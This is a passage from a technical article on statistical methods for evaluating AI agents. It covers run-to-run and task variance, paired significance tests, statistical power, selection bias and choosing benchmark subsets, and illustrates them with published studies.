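*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) gives a similar example with 400 runs and V_task five times V_run. Spreading the runs over 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%. More tasks are also better for an evaluator who wants the score on a fixed benchmark but has run only part of it, because repeats don't measure the agent's performance on the remaining tasks.

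This argument assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one. That is true when the tasks already exist, but writing and checking a new task can cost far more than rerunning an old one. Survey statisticians face the same problem when traveling to a new village costs more than interviewing another household there. Their solution, applied to agents, is

best T = √((cost of preparing a task / cost of a run) × (V_run / V_task)).

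If preparing a task costs ten times as much as a run, the variances in the table give a best T of 2.6, so two or three runs per task would be reasonable.

### When repeats are worth their cost

Once the evaluator has run every task in a fixed benchmark, only repeated runs can reduce the remaining error in the agent's score on it. DeepSWE-preview's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so averaging four passes reduces the standard error to 0.75 points, and averaging nine reduces it to 0.5.

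Measuring consistency also requires repeated runs. With one run per task, the total variance of the outcomes is always p(1 − p), so the data can't separate V_task from V_run. Two runs per task are enough to separate them. On a task with success probability p_i, two runs disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is twice the run variance on that task. V_run is therefore half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. If an agent's outcome changes on 20% of tasks, V_run is 0.10.

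An evaluator who mainly wants an average score can run most tasks once and repeat a random subset to estimate how much results vary between runs. If she wants to estimate pass^k, she needs at least k runs of each task, since the estimator can't be calculated with fewer.

### Counting 200 runs as 200 tasks

Repeated runs lead to a common mistake. An evaluator has 20 tasks with ten runs each, so she has 200 outcomes, and she puts n = 200 into the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n). With a score of 50%, this gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The correct value for new tasks, with the same V_task of 0.15 and V_run of 0.10, is

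√(0.15/20 + 0.10/200) = √0.0080 = 0.089,

or 8.9 points. Her nominal 95% interval extends about 7 points to each side when it should extend about 17.5, and it would contain the true score only about 56% of the time.

The formula's standard error of 3.5 points would be right for an evaluation of 200 different tasks, but she ran only 20. It is too large for a claim about those 20 tasks alone, where the standard error is 2.2 points, and too small for a claim about new tasks.

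Repeated runs of one task are related, like the variants of a template, so the earlier design effect applies, with the number of runs per task, T, in place of the group size. The intraclass correlation here is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10) = 0.6, and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 200 runs therefore give about as much information about new tasks as 31 tasks run once.

Mustahsan and colleagues first give the standard error of a score from n tasks and T runs as √(p(1 − p)/(nT)), which mistakenly counts every run as independent. They conclude that five or more runs would stabilize a score substantially. The decomposition above, which they present later, avoids this mistake. By that formula, with the variance ratio of five that they call typical, going from one run to five lowers the standard error by only about 7%.

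The published intervals match the later formula. For GPT-4o on 53 questions with 64 runs each, the reported score is 22.7% ± 8.7 points. The earlier formula would have given ± 1.4 points.

To avoid this mistake, the evaluator first averages the runs of each task, then calculates the standard error as the standard deviation of the n task averages divided by √n. This accounts for both kinds of chance without estimating V_task and V_run separately. If she uses a bootstrap, she should resample whole tasks with all their runs. With few tasks, the interval still needs the small-sample precautions from the previous section.

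### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that evaluators report the intraclass correlation (ICC) of repeated runs beside every score:

ICC = V_task / (V_task + V_run).

An ICC of 1 means that an agent solves each task either every time or never. An ICC of 0 means that its chance of success is the same on every task, so all the variation comes from differences between runs. The paper measured ICC on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant questions at three levels of difficulty, and on 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search, based on 64 runs per question. The V_run values are calculated from the paper's ICCs and between-task variances.

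| Questions | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o V_run | GPT-5 score | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 V_run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.043 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 |

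Six other configurations on FRAMES, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had ICCs between 0.617 and 0.713.

The ICC is a poor measure of an agent's consistency on its own, because it depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues, who treat a higher ICC as a sign of consistency, conclude that GPT-5 improved in consistency as well as accuracy. But GPT-5's run-to-run variance was also about twice as high, which suggests that it was less consistent. GPT-4o varied less because it failed nearly every question nearly every time. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rates differed much more from question to question. Reporting V_run or pass^k would measure consistency more directly.

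For the same reason, their advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also improves seems wrong. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and its successor solves every task 90% of the time. The score rises from 50% to 90%, while the ICC falls from 1 to 0. Most users would be better off with the successor, though not someone who needed only the tasks that the old agent always solved. The ICC is useful for planning, because it gives the design effect of repeated runs.

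Shares of variance from different studies also need careful comparison, because each depends on what else the researchers varied. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) collected 18,240 runs of coding agents with three Qwen3.5 models on four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA folds. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. The other 46% came from changes to the agent, such as the model, the time limit and the instructions, whereas in an ICC the rest comes from differences between tasks, so the 54% can't be compared with one minus an ICC from GAIA. With that much variation between repeats, a single run of each configuration would still have been weak evidence about which configuration was best.

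### Three runs, eight or thirty-two

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates levelled off at around those run counts. For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 1, the estimate fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.587 with eight and 0.561 with 64.

Much of that decline comes from how the paper calculates the ICC. It estimates V_task from the variance of the task averages, but with T runs those averages still contain run-to-run noise with variance V_run/T, which inflates the ICC when T is small. For Level 1, this noise alone would produce two-run estimates of about 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for GPT-5, close to the reported 0.648 and 0.797. Subtracting V_run/T from the estimate of V_task removes the bias, so an evaluator who does this could probably use fewer runs. The recommendation is also about estimating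 an ICC. An evaluator who wants an average score on new tasks would do better to use those runs on more tasks.

Bogavelli and colleagues settled on far fewer runs for voice agents. They repeatedly drew one to four of the five runs they had for each task and compared the resulting score with the five-run score. With three runs, the middle 95% of accuracy scores spanned 3.4 points for the median agent, and 97.6% of them were within two points of the five-run score. They decided three runs were enough for tests with accents and background noise, and kept five for the main results.

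This check overstates the precision of three runs because they are drawn from the same five runs that produce the score they are compared with. Five runs drawn from five would match that score perfectly. Applying the finite population correction from the previous section, we divide 3.4 points by √(1 − 3/5) and get a spread of about 5.4 points around the agent's true average on those tasks. The corresponding spread for five runs is 4.2 points. Three runs are still enough to detect the differences of 10 points or more that the paper reports between agents on its main measures, but not differences of two or three points.

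The voice agents were also less predictable than most of the agents on GAIA and FRAMES. Bogavelli and colleagues analyzed four of them in detail and found that run-to-run variation made up 53% to 67% of the variance in task completion within each of the benchmark's three domains. When V_run is this large, repeating tasks wastes less of the budget, but running new tasks is still at least as good for estimating an average score.

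*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) put far more of its budget into repeats, running agents 20 times on each of 21 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. The results below use the benchmark's original scoring.

| Model | pass@20 | pass^4 | pass^20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 29% | 10% |
| Mistral Large | 71% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 10% | 5% |
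| GPT-4o | 57% | 13% | 5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 43% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 solved 16 of the 21 tasks at least once in 20 runs, but only two every time. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. Mistral Large came second on pass@20 and fourth on pass^4, while GPT-4o moved from fourth to second. One run per task could not have shown either result.

An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a task may still fail sometimes, because the earlier upper limit of 16.8% for 20 clean results also applies to its failure rate on that task. Each model made 420 runs but on only 21 tasks, so the Wilson interval for the share of new, similar airline tasks that GPT-4.1 would solve in all of 20 runs is wide, from about 3% to 29%.

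## Telling two agents apart with little data

Suppose agent A solves 31 of 50 tasks and agent B solves 26, with one run per task, so A leads by 10 percentage points. Whether that lead is likely to hold on new tasks depends on how often the agents' results differed on the same task, which their scores don't show. If A solved every task that B solved and five more, their results differed on only those five tasks. But their results might have differed on 15 tasks, with A solving ten of them and B solving the other five.

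To compare them task by task, an evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each task, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The average of these paired differences is the gap between the two scores, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. If only A solved b of the tasks and only B solved c of them, then

gap = (b − c)/n

SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Unless the gap is large, this standard error is close to √(D/n), where D is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. With 15 disagreements in 50 tasks, it is √(0.3/50) = 0.077, or 7.7 points. With five disagreements, it is about 4.5 points.

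Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two agents' results:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

If two agents each score about 60% and disagree on 30% of tasks, their results have a correlation of about 0.38. That is toward the low end of the range Anthropic found for 2024 models.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

Treating two agents as tied when their 95% intervals overlap, as readers often do, misses many real differences. At scores near 60% on 50 tasks, each interval extends about 14 points on either side of the score, so the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 27 points. A test that treats the two scores as coming from separate samples of tasks requires a gap of 19 points. A paired test requires only about 15 points if the agents disagree on 30% of tasks.

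*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that edit games in Roblox Studio, with 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks. The scores ranged from 36.7% for GLM-4.7 to 51.7% for Claude Fable 5, and the 95% intervals overlapped for all 78 pairs of models. The paired comparison, which compares two models task by task, still distinguished 34 of those pairs. Based on the paper's standard errors, a test that ignored the pairing would distinguish only five, GLM-4.7 from each of the top five models.

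Two agents with nearly equal scores can still be good at different tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash finished 0.1 points apart, but their success rates differed clearly on 17 of the 84 tasks. One model did better on eight of these and the other on nine. In simulations of pairs of models with identical success rates, an average of only 0.6 tasks differed this clearly by chance. A buyer whose work resembles either group of tasks could have good reason to prefer the model that did better on it.

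### McNemar's test

When each agent runs each task once, the standard test is McNemar's, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

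The same gap can therefore be strong or weak evidence that one agent is better. In each row below, A leads by seven tasks, or 14 percentage points in a 50-task evaluation.

| Only A solved | Only B solved | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.21 |

In the opening example, A's 10-point lead has a p-value of 0.06 if the disagreements split 5 to 0 and 0.30 if they split 10 to 5, so neither split is significant at the 0.05 level. If every disagreement favors the same agent, significance requires at least six of them, since a 6-to-0 split gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. A significant gap on n tasks must therefore be at least 6/n, which is 12 points for 50 tasks.

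Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied the exact test to HAL's published runs. On AssistantBench, where they had 33 tasks, a gap had to be at least 18.2 points to be significant. The best and worst runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair of agents could have differed significantly.

Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 runs on 48 shared SWE-bench tasks. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 225 of the 561 pairs remained unresolved, meaning that the test could not separate the two runs. In one unresolved pair, the leading run cost $170.78 and the other cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower. Srinivasan and Menzies do not call unresolved agents equal. A 90% interval for the gap lay entirely within 10 points of zero for only 4.8% of the pairs, so most of the comparisons did not rule out a difference that would matter to a buyer.

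The comparison works only if both agents face the same tasks. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 9.5% each for agents based on o3 and Claude, and 21.4% for one based on Gemini. On the 70 prompts where graders had marked all three agents, no two agents differed significantly under McNemar's test. But the reported rates seem to come from a different set of prompts, because no whole number of acceptances out of 70 gives 9.5%. The test result may therefore not apply to Gemini's 12-point lead.

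McNemar's test requires one result per agent on each task. An evaluator with several runs per task instead analyzes the difference between the agents' average results on each task. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, uses the exact McNemar test where there was one run per item and a bootstrap that resamples whole items where there were three.

### The gap that 50 tasks can detect

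Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. An observed gap is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of studies to clear that threshold, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the resulting formula for the minimum detectable gap:

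minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × √(D/n).

With 50 tasks and D = 0.3, this is 2.80 × 7.7, or about 22 points. Solving for n gives the number of tasks needed to detect a gap δ:

n = 7.85 × D/δ².

To detect a 5-point gap, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.3/0.05², or about 940 tasks. Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed. The table gives rounded results for other cases.

| Share of tasks with different results | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
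| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,960 | 310 | 80 | impossible |
| 20% | 3,920 | 630 | 160 | 40 |
| 30% | 5,890 | 940 | 240 | 60 |

The formula is approximate, especially for small studies, but simulations agree with it fairly well. Srinivasan and Menzies used the disagreement patterns in the HAL runs and found that 80% power requires a true gap of 20.7 points on the 48 SWE-bench tasks, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The required gap is 30.2 points on the 50 TAU-bench airline tasks and 6.6 points on the 307 USACO programming problems.

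Statistical power depends on the share of disagreements as well as the number of tasks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a 60-task comparison would detect a 5-point improvement only 7.9% of the time, and that 157 tasks would give 80% power. The calculation gives 157 tasks rather than 940 because it assumes that the change to the agent fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none. That may be reasonable for a small addition to a scaffold. But two agents built on different models usually each solve some tasks that the other fails, so the evaluator should estimate D from earlier results or a pilot.

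Repeated runs help if much of the disagreement between two agents is luck. If each agent has the opening section's run-to-run variance of 0.105, luck accounts for 0.21 of the 0.30 variance in their paired differences, and lasting differences in which tasks each can solve account for the other 0.09. Running all 50 tasks ten times with each agent lowers the detectable gap from 22 to 13 points. Spending the same budget on 500 tasks with one run each would lower it to 7. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but even unlimited repeats would leave it at 6.6.

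Repeats are more useful if the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes nine passes per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%, using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. Nine passes through the benchmark's 500 tasks are 4,500 runs per agent.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

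A study with low power usually misses a real difference and exaggerates any it does find. If agent A is truly 5 points better than agent B, and an evaluator compares them on 50 tasks where their results differ on 30%, the standard error of the gap is about 7.7 points. The observed gap is then significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 7.7, or about 15 points, which is three times the true gap.

This study has about 10% power by the normal approximation. Its significant results average about 19 points, nearly four times the true gap, and about one in 20 of them favors the weaker agent. With 940 tasks, an observed gap of 3.5 points would be enough for significance, and significant results would average 5.6 points.

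The paired difference is unbiased. If evaluators reported all such 50-task studies, the average gap would be 5 points. The exaggeration comes from reporting only the significant ones, as researchers do when they announce only changes that "worked". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to analyze power before they run anything. It cites Card and colleagues (2020), who found both low power and exaggerated effects on GLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks.

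A reader who sees only the published result can still check its confidence interval. A 16-point gap in this study would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 31 points, which includes the true value of 5. The result is decent evidence that A is better, but a poor estimate of the size of the gap.

### The best of 20 configurations

Developers often try many prompts, scaffolds and settings, then report the highest score. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true success rate of 60%, and a developer scores each on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 13 points above the true rate on average. With two configurations, the highest score would be about 4 points too high on average, with five about 8, and with ten about 11.

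These figures assume independent scores, as if each configuration had its own random set of tasks. When all 20 run the same tasks, an easy set raises every score and gives none an advantage. If each pair disagrees on 30% of the tasks, the winner's expected advantage from luck is 1.87 × √(0.15/50), or about 10 points, which is still larger than many of the improvements developers hope to find.

The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the selection. A winner that solved 37 of the 50 tasks would have a Wilson interval from slightly above 60% to 84%, which just excludes its true rate. Rerunning only the tasks that an agent failed and counting any new successes also inflates its score, because this can reverse unlucky failures but not lucky successes.

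The remedy is to score the winner again on fresh tasks that played no part in the choice. A developer with 100 tasks could choose the configuration using 50 and report its score on the other 50. The second score is unbiased, though its standard error is about 7 points. If the developer then changes the agent in response to that score, the second set of tasks is no longer fresh. Rerunning the winner on the original tasks removes the luck of the first runs, but its score may still be too high if its strengths happen to suit those tasks.

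Choosing a good agent takes less evidence than proving that it is the best. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this choice on the recorded HAL results using successive halving, a method that tests every candidate briefly, drops the lower-scoring half and tests the rest further. At a quarter of the cost of the full SWE-bench evaluation, the method chose the highest-scoring run within a cost limit 60.5% of the time, but on average its choice scored only 1.4 points below the highest. This is a good result for a buyer, but the gap was measured on the same 48 tasks, and the highest score on them may be partly luck.

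### Repeated checks and many tests

An evaluator can also find false differences by checking the results too often. Suppose two agents are equally good, and she tests for a difference after every 100 tasks and plans to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. A single check gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14% with five checks and about 19% with ten. The same problem arises, less visibly, when she adds more tasks only because the first result was "almost significant".

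Choosing a stopping rule in advance solves this. She can set the number of tasks and test once at the end. To allow early stopping, she can plan five equally spaced checks and require p below 0.016 at each, which keeps the total false-positive rate near 5%. Stopping because the budget has run out does not raise that rate, as long as the results did not influence the decision.

Testing many subgroups raises the same problem. If two equally good agents face ten separate categories of tasks, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need p below 0.005. In McNemar's test, reaching that threshold takes at least nine disagreements in one category, all in the same direction. Fifty tasks split evenly into ten categories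 leave only five in each, too few for significance even without the correction.

The Holm correction gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Turkel and colleagues separated 34 pairs of models, and 15 of them remained separated after this correction.

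Benjamini and Hochberg's method has the looser aim of keeping the expected share of reported findings that are false below a chosen level, such as 5%. In Srinivasan and Menzies' SWE-bench comparisons, 36.9% of pairs were unresolved without a correction, 40.1% with this method and 62.6% with Bonferroni. The looser method seems suitable for drawing up a shortlist, and Bonferroni or Holm for a claim where one false finding would have serious consequences. Srinivasan and Menzies note that the looser method's guarantee may not hold exactly here, because the comparisons share runs and tasks.

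Any correction for multiple comparisons has to account for every test that was run. An evaluator who compares two agents on ten categories and reports only the one with a difference has still run ten tests. It is simpler to name one main comparison in advance and describe the rest as exploratory.

### Three in ten and six in ten

Two reports from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, show how hard it is to tell agents apart with ten attempts each. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed a simulated network range in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

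The success rate doubled in the sample, from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. Because these are separate attempts at one task, there are no pairs to compare, and the suitable test is Fisher's exact test. Given nine successes in 20 attempts, a random division into two groups of ten would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). A 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 60.

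The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts, so the newer one would have needed 9 successes in 10 for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

The counts show that both checkpoints can complete the range, since one genuine success is enough to prove that. By the Wilson interval, the newer checkpoint's success rate under these test conditions is probably between 31% and 83%. The best single estimate of the improvement is still 30 percentage points. A p-value of 0.37 doesn't rule out that the checkpoints are equally capable, but it isn't evidence that they are.

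AISI also tested the checkpoints on a second range, which the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never completed. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.21 for that range alone, and an exact test that combines both ranges gives about 0.07. AISI's statement that the newer checkpoint "delivered stronger cyber results" accurately describes the results, and an underlying improvement seems likely. But with only two ranges, even hundreds of attempts would provide little evidence about how the checkpoints compare on other networks.

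### CogArena's six-trial test

A single run of a test can also have too few trials (individual questions or decisions) to detect the effect it is meant to measure. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser and checked whether their responses showed the patterns typical of people. The main study ran four inexpensive models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.4 nano) ten times on each experiment.

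One of the patterns is a preference, in moral dilemmas, for saving people who obey the law. Humans choose to save them 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Detecting a preference of this size with 80% power takes about fifty trials, according to the paper's power analysis, but each run includes only six. With six trials, the one-sided test reaches significance only if the agent saves the law-abiding people every time, since five out of six gives p = 0.11. An agent with exactly the human preference would do this in about 10% of its runs (0.68⁶).

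The agents passed this test in 3 of the 17 runs where it could be applied. This is slightly more than the 10% we would expect from agents that share the preference, so the low pass rate is not evidence that they lack it. The power analysis also showed that another test could never reach significance, because with only four trials even a perfect result gives p = 0.06. Fernandez and colleagues removed that test from the benchmark.

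Low power also affects the benchmark's scores. A pattern earns one point if it is significant, half a point if it is in the expected direction but not significant, and no points otherwise. On the six-trial test, an agent with the human preference would average about 0.4 points, even if its trials were independent. With fifty trials, the same agent would average about 0.9, so the score depends partly on the number of trials.

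CogArena tests 39 patterns and does not correct for the number of tests. Fernandez and colleagues instead ran an agent that pressed random keys, which averaged 0.184 on this part of the benchmark, against 0.490 for the four models in runs with enough data. The random agent's score is a sensible reference for the overall score because it includes the points that chance alone produces, but it doesn't help detect a real preference that the six-trial test misses. Analyzing each model's ten runs together may be the easiest way to do that, since it would provide up to 60 of these trials, about as many as the power analysis requires.

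## Which tasks to keep and what the smaller set preserves

An evaluator who can run only part of a benchmark has to choose which tasks to keep. Random sampling is the simplest method, and the earlier formulas give its error. Other methods use earlier agents' results to pick tasks that should be more informative than a random set of the same size. How well these methods work depends on whether the evaluator wants an agent's full-benchmark score or only its rank.

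### How the selection methods work

Random sampling gives every task the same chance of selection. The average score across all possible subsets equals the full score, but any one subset can be unusually easy or happen to suit one agent.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the benchmark into groups, such as topics or levels of difficulty, draws a fixed number of tasks from each, and weights each group's score by its share of the benchmark. Suppose 80% of the tasks involve web browsing and 20% involve coding, and an agent solves 70% of the web tasks and 20% of the coding tasks. Its score on the full benchmark is 60%. Without the weights, an evaluator who sampled equal numbers of web and coding tasks would estimate it at 45%.

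Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, two methods from 2024, were designed to pick representative questions from question-and-answer benchmarks with thousands of questions. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. Both start with a table of many earlier models' results on every question. Anchor Points groups questions on which the same models tended to succeed and fail, then keeps the most central question of each group and weights its result by the number of questions in the group. tinyBenchmarks first fits a statistical model to the whole table, then groups the questions by their estimated difficulty and other estimated properties.

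Both methods assume that if earlier models tended to fail two questions together, new models will too. They also need the table of results, which tinyBenchmarks built from 319 models, and running that many agents would be extremely expensive. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much each question draws on 16 skills and kinds of knowledge, then grouped the questions by these ratings, without using past results. Using 0.5% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of language models, they predicted models' full scores with an average error of 2.9%. These models answered questions without an agent scaffold.

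Greedy search builds the subset one task at a time, each time adding the task that most improves the prediction of the earlier agents' full scores. With only a few dozen earlier agents, some combinations of tasks will match the full scores by luck, and that match won't carry over to new agents.

Ndzomga proposes a simple filter that requires no search. The evaluator keeps only the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among earlier agents.

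### Why tasks near a 50% pass rate are informative

The filter is based on item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests. In its simplest form, the theory gives an agent of ability θ the following chance of solving a task of difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. A task is useful for measuring ability if a slightly better agent has a noticeably better chance of solving it. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single result. The information that one result carries about ability is the squared slope divided by the variance:

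I = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

A task's information peaks at 0.25 when the agent has a 50% chance of solving it. It is still 0.21 at 30% or 70%, but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. One task at 50% therefore provides as much information about the agent's ability as nearly three tasks at 10%.

By this formula, tasks with pass rates between about 15% and 85% carry at least half the maximum information. Ndzomga chose the narrower band of 30–70% in advance, aiming to cut roughly half the tasks. In a later check on seven benchmarks, a band of 10–90% removed about 30% of the tasks and left the ranking almost unchanged. A band of 45–55% removed about 90% but preserved the ranking less well and less consistently.

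The p in the formula is one agent's chance of success, but the filter uses the pass rate of all earlier agents. Suppose an average agent solves task X 50% of the time and a harder task, Y, 10% of the time. By the formula, an agent that solves X 90% of the time solves Y 50% of the time. For this agent, Y carries nearly three times as much information as X, but the filter keeps X and drops Y. The filter therefore works better for agents in the middle of a leaderboard than for those at the top, and it works less well as agents improve.

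The formula also assumes that all tasks separate strong agents from weak ones equally well. If a faulty grader passed half of all submissions at random, the filter would keep the task because its pass rate would be 50%, even though its results would be unrelated to ability. More elaborate statistical models add a discrimination parameter, a, for each task, which changes the information to a²p(1 − p). Estimating this parameter takes a lot of data. Bean and colleagues cite later work suggesting that even about 300 AI models are too few to fit the version in tinyBenchmarks properly.

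### Ndzomga's test on eight benchmarks

Ndzomga compared the filter with other methods on results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Seven of the eight benchmarks come from HAL. Each has 13 to 38 agents, two scaffolds, and usually one run per task. The eighth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 command-line tasks, five runs per task, and 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds.

Each test used some of the agents to choose tasks and then predicted the results of other agents. For rankings, the agent's average on the chosen tasks is enough. To predict full scores, Ndzomga used ridge regression, which gives each chosen task a weight but penalizes large weights. The accuracy of these predictions is

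R² = 1 − Σ(actual score − predicted score)² / Σ(actual score − average score)².

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than predicting the average score for every agent. If agents' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.90 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 points and an R² of 0.54 to about 10 points.

Ndzomga used five validation schemes, which differ in how new agents relate to the earlier ones. In the table, ρ is Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual ranks. The "best" columns show results for whichever selection method did best on each benchmark, and the "average" columns show the mean across all methods.

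| Agents to predict | ρ, best | ρ, average | R², best | R², average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, from others on the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One at a time, from all others | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Each new agent, from those submitted before it | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All agents on one scaffold, from the other scaffolds | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
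| A random 20%, from the other 80% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The best rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while R² fell as low as 0.54. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever method did best on each benchmark, and an evaluator has to choose a method before seeing the results. With the 30–70% filter alone, ρ averaged 0.91 and R² averaged 0.67 over all eight benchmarks.

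Ndzomga attributes the fall in R² to differences between old and new agents. The drop to 0.65 with an unfamiliar scaffold fits that explanation, but the lowest value comes from random splits, where new agents do not differ systematically from old ones. Small test groups are probably part of the reason. In the HAL benchmarks, 20% of the agents is only three to eight, and if their scores are close, even small errors give a low R².

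The next table shows how well the filtered subset and random subsets of the same size preserved each benchmark's ranking, averaged over the validation schemes. SWE-bench here is HAL's 50-task version.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept by the filter | ρ, filter | ρ, average random subset | ρ, worst random subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
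| TAU-bench airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on every benchmark except SciCode. Its advantage over an average random subset was 0.02 or less on four benchmarks and about 0.1 on the other three. The worst random subsets did much worse, but each was the lowest of 100 draws repeated under several schemes. Such a bad draw is unlikely, but an evaluator who draws only one subset can't tell whether she got one.

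The filter works poorly on SciCode, which tests scientific programming. Only four of its 65 tasks fall in the band, because most are too hard for nearly all the agents, so Ndzomga excludes SciCode from the main results. If fewer than 10% of a benchmark's tasks fall in the band, Ndzomga advises widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%, and running the full benchmark if the distribution is still too skewed.

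Most of the filter's benefit seems to come from dropping the hardest tasks. Keeping the easiest tasks worked almost as well as the filter, with an average ρ of 0.89, because on benchmarks full of hard tasks the easiest ones are mostly in the middle band. Keeping the hardest tasks gave a ρ of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36, which is much worse than predicting the average score for every agent. Greedy search had an average ρ of 0.84. It ranked agents better than any other method on Terminal-Bench, which has 101 agents, but its ρ was only 0.61 on Online Mind2Web, which has 22.

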